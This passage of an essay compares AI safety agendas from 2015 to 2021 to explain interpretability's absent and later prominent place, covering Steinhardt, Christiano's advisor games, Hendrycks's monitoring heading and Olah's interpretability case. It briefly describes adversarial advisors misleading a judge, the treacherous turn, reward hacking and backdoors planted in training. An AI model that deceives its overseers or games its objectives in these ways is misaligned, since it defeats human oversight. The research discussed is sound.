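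Steinhardt also listed opacity first among four faults common in machine learning models. Engineers usually coped by checking which inputs had most influenced each wrong prediction, but he thought this took too much effort to be a long-term solution. The other three faults were that models are monolithic (engineers can't change one part without affecting the rest), fragile (they fail easily under distributional shift) and poorly understood. In his example of fragility, a program that labeled names in text was 92 percent accurate on one dataset and 58 percent on another that looked similar.

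He used "poorly understood" to mean that researchers could rarely tell in advance whether a model would work in a new situation. He distinguished this from opacity, which concerns the model's current internal workings. A year later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had a whole section on distributional shift, which covers both fragility and the difficulty of predicting failure. It addressed internal workings only in the one line in Section 8.

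Steinhardt's list of possible global catastrophes also includes opaque systems. He blamed opacity for problems such as the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading helped make stock prices suddenly plunge. He also warned that people might lose the ability to understand or intervene in systems that help run a government or an economy. So one of the authors had already named opacity as a cause of accidents, which contradicts the claim in the sorting-rule argument that it is not one.

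*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a later agenda by Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt (2021), instead uses the same crash as an example of poor robustness, because the trading systems overreacted to unusual conditions and set off a feedback loop. Neither text examines the crash in detail. Both descriptions could be true, and an author who had to choose one heading for the crash could reasonably choose either.

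None of Steinhardt's five directions became one of the five problems under its own name, so the absence of transparency does not suggest that the group singled it out for removal. The closest match is weakly supervised learning, by which he meant inferring what people value from incomplete and unreliable evidence. It resembles scalable oversight. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses formal verification, another of his directions, in Section 8 but does not make it one of the five problems.

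### Christiano's attempt to test understanding

*Paul Christiano's AI control blog* collects essays that he called "speculations on the design of safe, efficient AI systems". Steinhardt's essay cites one of them, *Advisor games* (2015), as a possible way to make transparency testable. In it, Christiano wrote that people's lack of understanding of machine learning systems "is an important part of most AI risk scenarios". He wanted to know whether researchers could make a system's reasoning understandable without making the system much less powerful.

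He proposed that a decision counts as understood if a person can tell it from a bad one by looking at explanations, without trying both. To test this, he imagined a game with two AI advisors and a human judge. In a medical version, each advisor suggests a diagnosis. The friendly advisor tries to get the judge to choose well and the adversarial one badly, but the judge doesn't know which is which. The judge can question both, and the advisors can cite past cases or point out flaws in each other's reasoning.

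A solution consists of a program F for the friendly advisor and a procedure J for the judge. If u(F, J, A) is the judge's average payoff against an adversary A, the solution is good when

min_A u(F, J, A)

is high, meaning that the judge does well even against the most effective adversary. The game makes sense only when the judge can't do the task alone. For a vision task, Christiano suggested that the judge close their eyes, so that a vision system would count as understandable if it could convince a blind person that its answer was right.

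Christiano then found a way to win the game without understanding anything. The designers choose an algorithm they already know works, and the friendly advisor follows it. If the advisors disagree, the judge asks them to narrow the disagreement to a single step and checks that step. Each round can halve the disputed part of the computation, so this takes few rounds. The judge learns which advisor followed the algorithm but not why the algorithm's answer is right, and so still has to trust the algorithm.

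He considered several repairs, such as keeping the judge ignorant of the algorithm or limiting what the advisors could remember from training, but found none very satisfactory. He concluded that nobody had clearly stated what understandable behavior means, and that for now the game seemed approachable only in very simple domains.

This is good evidence for the testability explanation, at least in Christiano's case, because he had tried to write down a precise test of understanding and had found a serious defect in it. But the 2016 paper includes other flawed proposals, such as the penalty on empowerment, so a defect alone may not have been enough to keep the game out. The game also has a limited connection to interpretability as Olah practiced it, because the judge evaluates explanations and may never look inside a network.

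In another essay, *Research directions in AI control*, Christiano listed the four directions he found most attractive. One was using human feedback efficiently, because its scarcity might be a serious bottleneck. The 2016 paper made nearly the same concern one of its five problems. Another of his four directions was explaining human judgments and disagreements. He included it because his preferred approach to AI control "requires humans to understand AIs' plans and beliefs", and nobody knew how to solve the same problem even between humans. The 2016 paper has no section on that concern.

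In the same essay he said he wanted to rely on supervised learning and RL, and to assume as little as possible about other techniques. His interest in RL evidently didn't stop him from thinking people needed to understand what an AI was planning. This counts against the RL explanation, or at least against applying it to all six authors.

*AI alignment topics*, a list of 20 topics that Christiano drew up for funding, includes transparency. He asked whether researchers could understand the internal behavior of sophisticated models well enough to prevent "exotic failures like a treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so. He wanted methods that would predictably keep working on very powerful models. The list also includes semi-supervised RL, which appears in the 2016 paper too.

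Christiano expected to fund topics outside the usual research in machine learning, or people with unusual backgrounds, whereas "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was meant to win over people inside the field. This difference in audience may partly explain why transparency is on the list. But the list is undated, so better methods could also be a reason, and a list of 20 topics has more room than a list of five problems.

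### A new list in 2021

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* is the closest thing to a sequel. Hendrycks and his co-authors call it a "revised and expanded collection of concrete problems", written with five years of hindsight, and like the 2016 authors they say their problems are ready for research. They divide the subject by what researchers do about hazards:

- Robustness is about withstanding them, including unusual events and deliberate attacks.
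- Monitoring is about identifying them.
- Alignment is about steering models toward goals that are hard to specify.
- Systemic safety is about reducing hazards in the setting where people use a model, for example by improving cybersecurity.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) compares the two lists and finds that the 2016 list concentrates on robustness and alignment, while the 2021 list also covers monitoring and systemic effects. In the 2021 list, research on looking inside models falls under monitoring and isn't one of the four headings, and the main text doesn't use the word "interpretability". The relevant section, "Hidden Model Functionality", covers two dangers.

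A backdoor is a flaw that an attacker plants during training. In the authors' example, a face recognition system that controls the entrance to a building works normally, except that it lets in anyone wearing a particular piece of jewelry. Ordinary tests would miss this unless a tester happened to wear the jewelry. The authors recommend better backdoor detectors and a competition in which some researchers plant flaws and others look for them.

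The other danger is an ability that the designers didn't expect. Larger versions of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, could do arithmetic without being explicitly taught to. The authors ask for tools to inspect models and foresee such abilities, and suggest trying to use a model's weights alone to predict what it can do. They also suggest implanting hidden functions in models to test whether detection methods can find them.

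The 2021 agenda fits the sorting-rule explanation, because it included inspection once there was a heading for identifying hazards. Calibration moved to that heading too. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" treated it as part of distributional shift, but the 2021 paper puts it under monitoring because well-calibrated confidence helps people decide when to override a model. Hendrycks and his co-authors also note that monitoring helps with "proxy gaming", their broader term for problems like reward hacking. They still gave monitoring its own heading, so a tool that helps with other problems can evidently be listed separately.

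The testability explanation fits about as well, since inspection came with planted flaws that researchers could count. The readiness explanation fits less well, because interpretability had advanced considerably by 2021, yet Steinhardt helped write an agenda that gave it less prominence than he had when writing alone in 2015. His three co-authors may account for some of the difference, since he might have written a different agenda by himself.

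### Olah's case for looking inside networks

In 2021, Open Philanthropy asked for research proposals on AI alignment. Olah's *Interpretability*, written for the section on that topic, called for work toward reverse engineering trained networks by turning their parameters into algorithms that a person can read. He compared the parameters to a computer program's low-level instructions. Software engineers can read and reason about code as well as test it, and he wanted auditors to be able to do the same with a network.

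Olah's main argument rests on a distinction between known and unknown safety problems. A known problem is one that people can easily anticipate before they deploy a model, or easily observe in its behavior, so they can test for it and correct it with feedback. An unknown problem is one that nobody thought to test for. Olah added that even when people foresee a danger, they may not know whether training has removed it or only hidden it until the model encounters a new situation.

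By this standard, most of the experiments proposed in 2016 concern known problems. The researchers put vases in the room or give the agent a delusion box, so they know what to watch for. Amodei and colleagues also worried about dangers nobody had listed, but they proposed training an agent to be generally careful, whereas Olah wanted people to be able to discover what the agent had learned. A benchmark for finding something unexpected is harder to write, because whoever writes it has to know the answer. Auditing games address this by hiding the answer from the investigators.

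Olah's example of an unexpected finding came from CLIP, an OpenAI model that connects images with text. Researchers found neurons in it related to topics such as religion, pregnancy, disability and mental health, while most work on bias had concentrated on a few categories like race and gender. They could also see how the model used some of these neurons. For example, one that responded to Asian culture made the phrase "I feel pressured" more likely.

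Olah acknowledged that nobody fully understood any network that did something substantial. Researchers had come closest with InceptionV1, an image classifier, where they had explained about 30 percent of the neurons. The largest part of a network that anyone had reverse engineered had about 50,000 parameters, and language models were many orders of magnitude bigger. Many neurons also responded to unrelated things, which makes the connections between them harder to interpret. An auditor who found that a neuron for "female" strengthens one for "nurse" and weakens one for "doctor" would probably call that bias, but would have much less evidence of it if a neuron for wheels, women and trees strengthened one for cars, nurses and waterfalls.

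Olah recommended interpretability to other researchers in 2021 despite the weakness of its methods. By then, newcomers had a reliable way to begin. He wrote that a beginner could pick a network, find new features, and expect a fairly interesting result. A student in 2016 couldn't count on that, which fits the limited version of the readiness explanation.

He also proposed three ways to tell whether researchers had fully understood a network:

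1. They have a theory of what every neuron does and can check it one layer at a time. If the theories about one layer are correct, the weights should produce the features they expect in the next.
2. They can explain every weight. A wheel detector should strengthen a car detector only when the wheels are at the bottom, because that is where cars have them.
3. They can write the weights by hand, without consulting the original network, and reproduce it.

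According to Olah, researchers had roughly met all three standards for the part of InceptionV1 that detects curves. The third standard is the easiest to turn into a test, since anyone can compare a handmade network with the original. No such comparison was available for the pictures that the 2016 paper cites, so Olah's text supports the testability explanation as well as the readiness one.

### Interpretability at Anthropic

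Dario Amodei and Olah were among the seven people who left OpenAI to start Anthropic in early 2021. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), Daniela Amodei, the company's president, said its founders had wanted to make "a focused research bet" on AI systems that are steerable, interpretable and reliable. She described work on making models more capable as a central pillar, with safety research wrapped around it. Her examples of safety research were interpretability, training with human feedback, the effects of models on society, and predicting what larger models will be able to do.

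Interpretability was therefore one of several parts of the plan from the start. Dario Amodei said in the same interview that some of the founders were excited about interpretability, while others cared more about learning from human preferences or about policy. A company has to divide work among people with different skills, so an interpretability team is a natural choice. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by their origin, so it did not have to divide work this way.

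He also said the company studied large language models because, in the previous couple of years, they had begun to show some of the properties that worried him about future systems, which "maybe wasn't even true five years ago". One was that abilities could appear suddenly. A model with five billion parameters always failed to add two three-digit numbers, while one with 100 billion got the answer right 70 or 80 percent of the time.

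Both 2021 agendas address jumps in ability. Hendrycks and his co-authors wanted to foresee them, and Olah wanted to know what happens inside a network when one occurs. This motive depends on models that didn't exist in 2016, so none of the four explanations includes it. The motive may partly explain interpretability's later prominence, whatever the reason for its omission from the earlier list.

### What the comparisons can separate

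The lists differ in several ways at once:

| List | What it is organized by | Intended audience | Place of interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, 2015 | Faults, risks and research directions | AI researchers | One of five directions, and also a fault and a risk |
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Where an accident originates | Machine learning researchers, including skeptics | One line among related topics |
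| Christiano's funding topics, undated | Open questions | People outside the usual research | One of 20 topics |
| Hendrycks and co-authors, 2021 | What researchers do about hazards | Machine learning researchers | Part of monitoring |
| Olah, 2021 | Whether people can foresee a problem | Applicants for safety grants | The whole subject |

The prediction from the sorting rule holds in every row, since interpretability has a larger place in each list that is organized some other way. This is weaker evidence for the rule than it looks, because Olah's text was already about interpretability and a list of 20 topics would probably include it under almost any scheme. A different scheme also doesn't guarantee interpretability a heading, since it has none among MIRI's eight topics in 2016 or the four categories of 2021.

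The comparisons with 2021 are weak evidence for any one explanation over the others, because all the proposed causes had changed by then. Interpretability had better methods, researchers had ways to test them, and much of the attention once given to game-playing agents had shifted to language models. The later lists also sorted problems differently and had mostly new co-authors. The lists could look the same whichever of these changes made interpretability central.

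Steinhardt's essay is easier to compare with the 2016 paper, because only a year separates them. Interpretability didn't become less ready for research in that time, and both texts were for AI researchers. But the 2016 paper sorted problems by a different rule, gave more attention to RL, proposed experiments for each problem, and had five co-authors besides Steinhardt. Any of these differences could explain why transparency was left out.

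The co-authors' interests are the least obvious explanation for the omission, since the group included both Christiano and Olah. If each author had argued for the subjects he cared about most, transparency should have been more prominent in 2016 than in 2015. The kind of paper they were writing probably made them less likely to include it, unless Olah himself preferred to leave it out.

### Whether it now counts as safety research

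Interpretability's place in AI safety no longer depends on these few authors. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two research databases for papers published up to November 1, 2023. They found 2,666 papers, added 117 by following citations from 11 influential works, including "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and kept 383 after reading them.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers by the type of risk each addressed. "Lack of monitoring", the category that contains interpretability, was the second most common of eight, after noise and outliers in data. Unsafe exploration, which the 2016 paper had called arguably the most studied of its problems, came fifth. The two most cited examples under monitoring are both about interpretability. One tests whether saliency maps can be trusted, and the other looks for human concepts inside image networks. Mechanistic interpretability,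 which investigates how a network's internal workings cause its decisions, was also one of their categories of method.

The ranking somewhat overstates interpretability's share, because the monitoring category also covers privacy violations and breaches of ethical principles. But the review probably undercounts interpretability in other ways. The search required a word such as "safe", "robust" or "align" and did not include "interpretability", so it could easily have missed a paper on understanding networks. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also relied mainly on peer-reviewed work, while companies such as Anthropic publish much of their interpretability research themselves.
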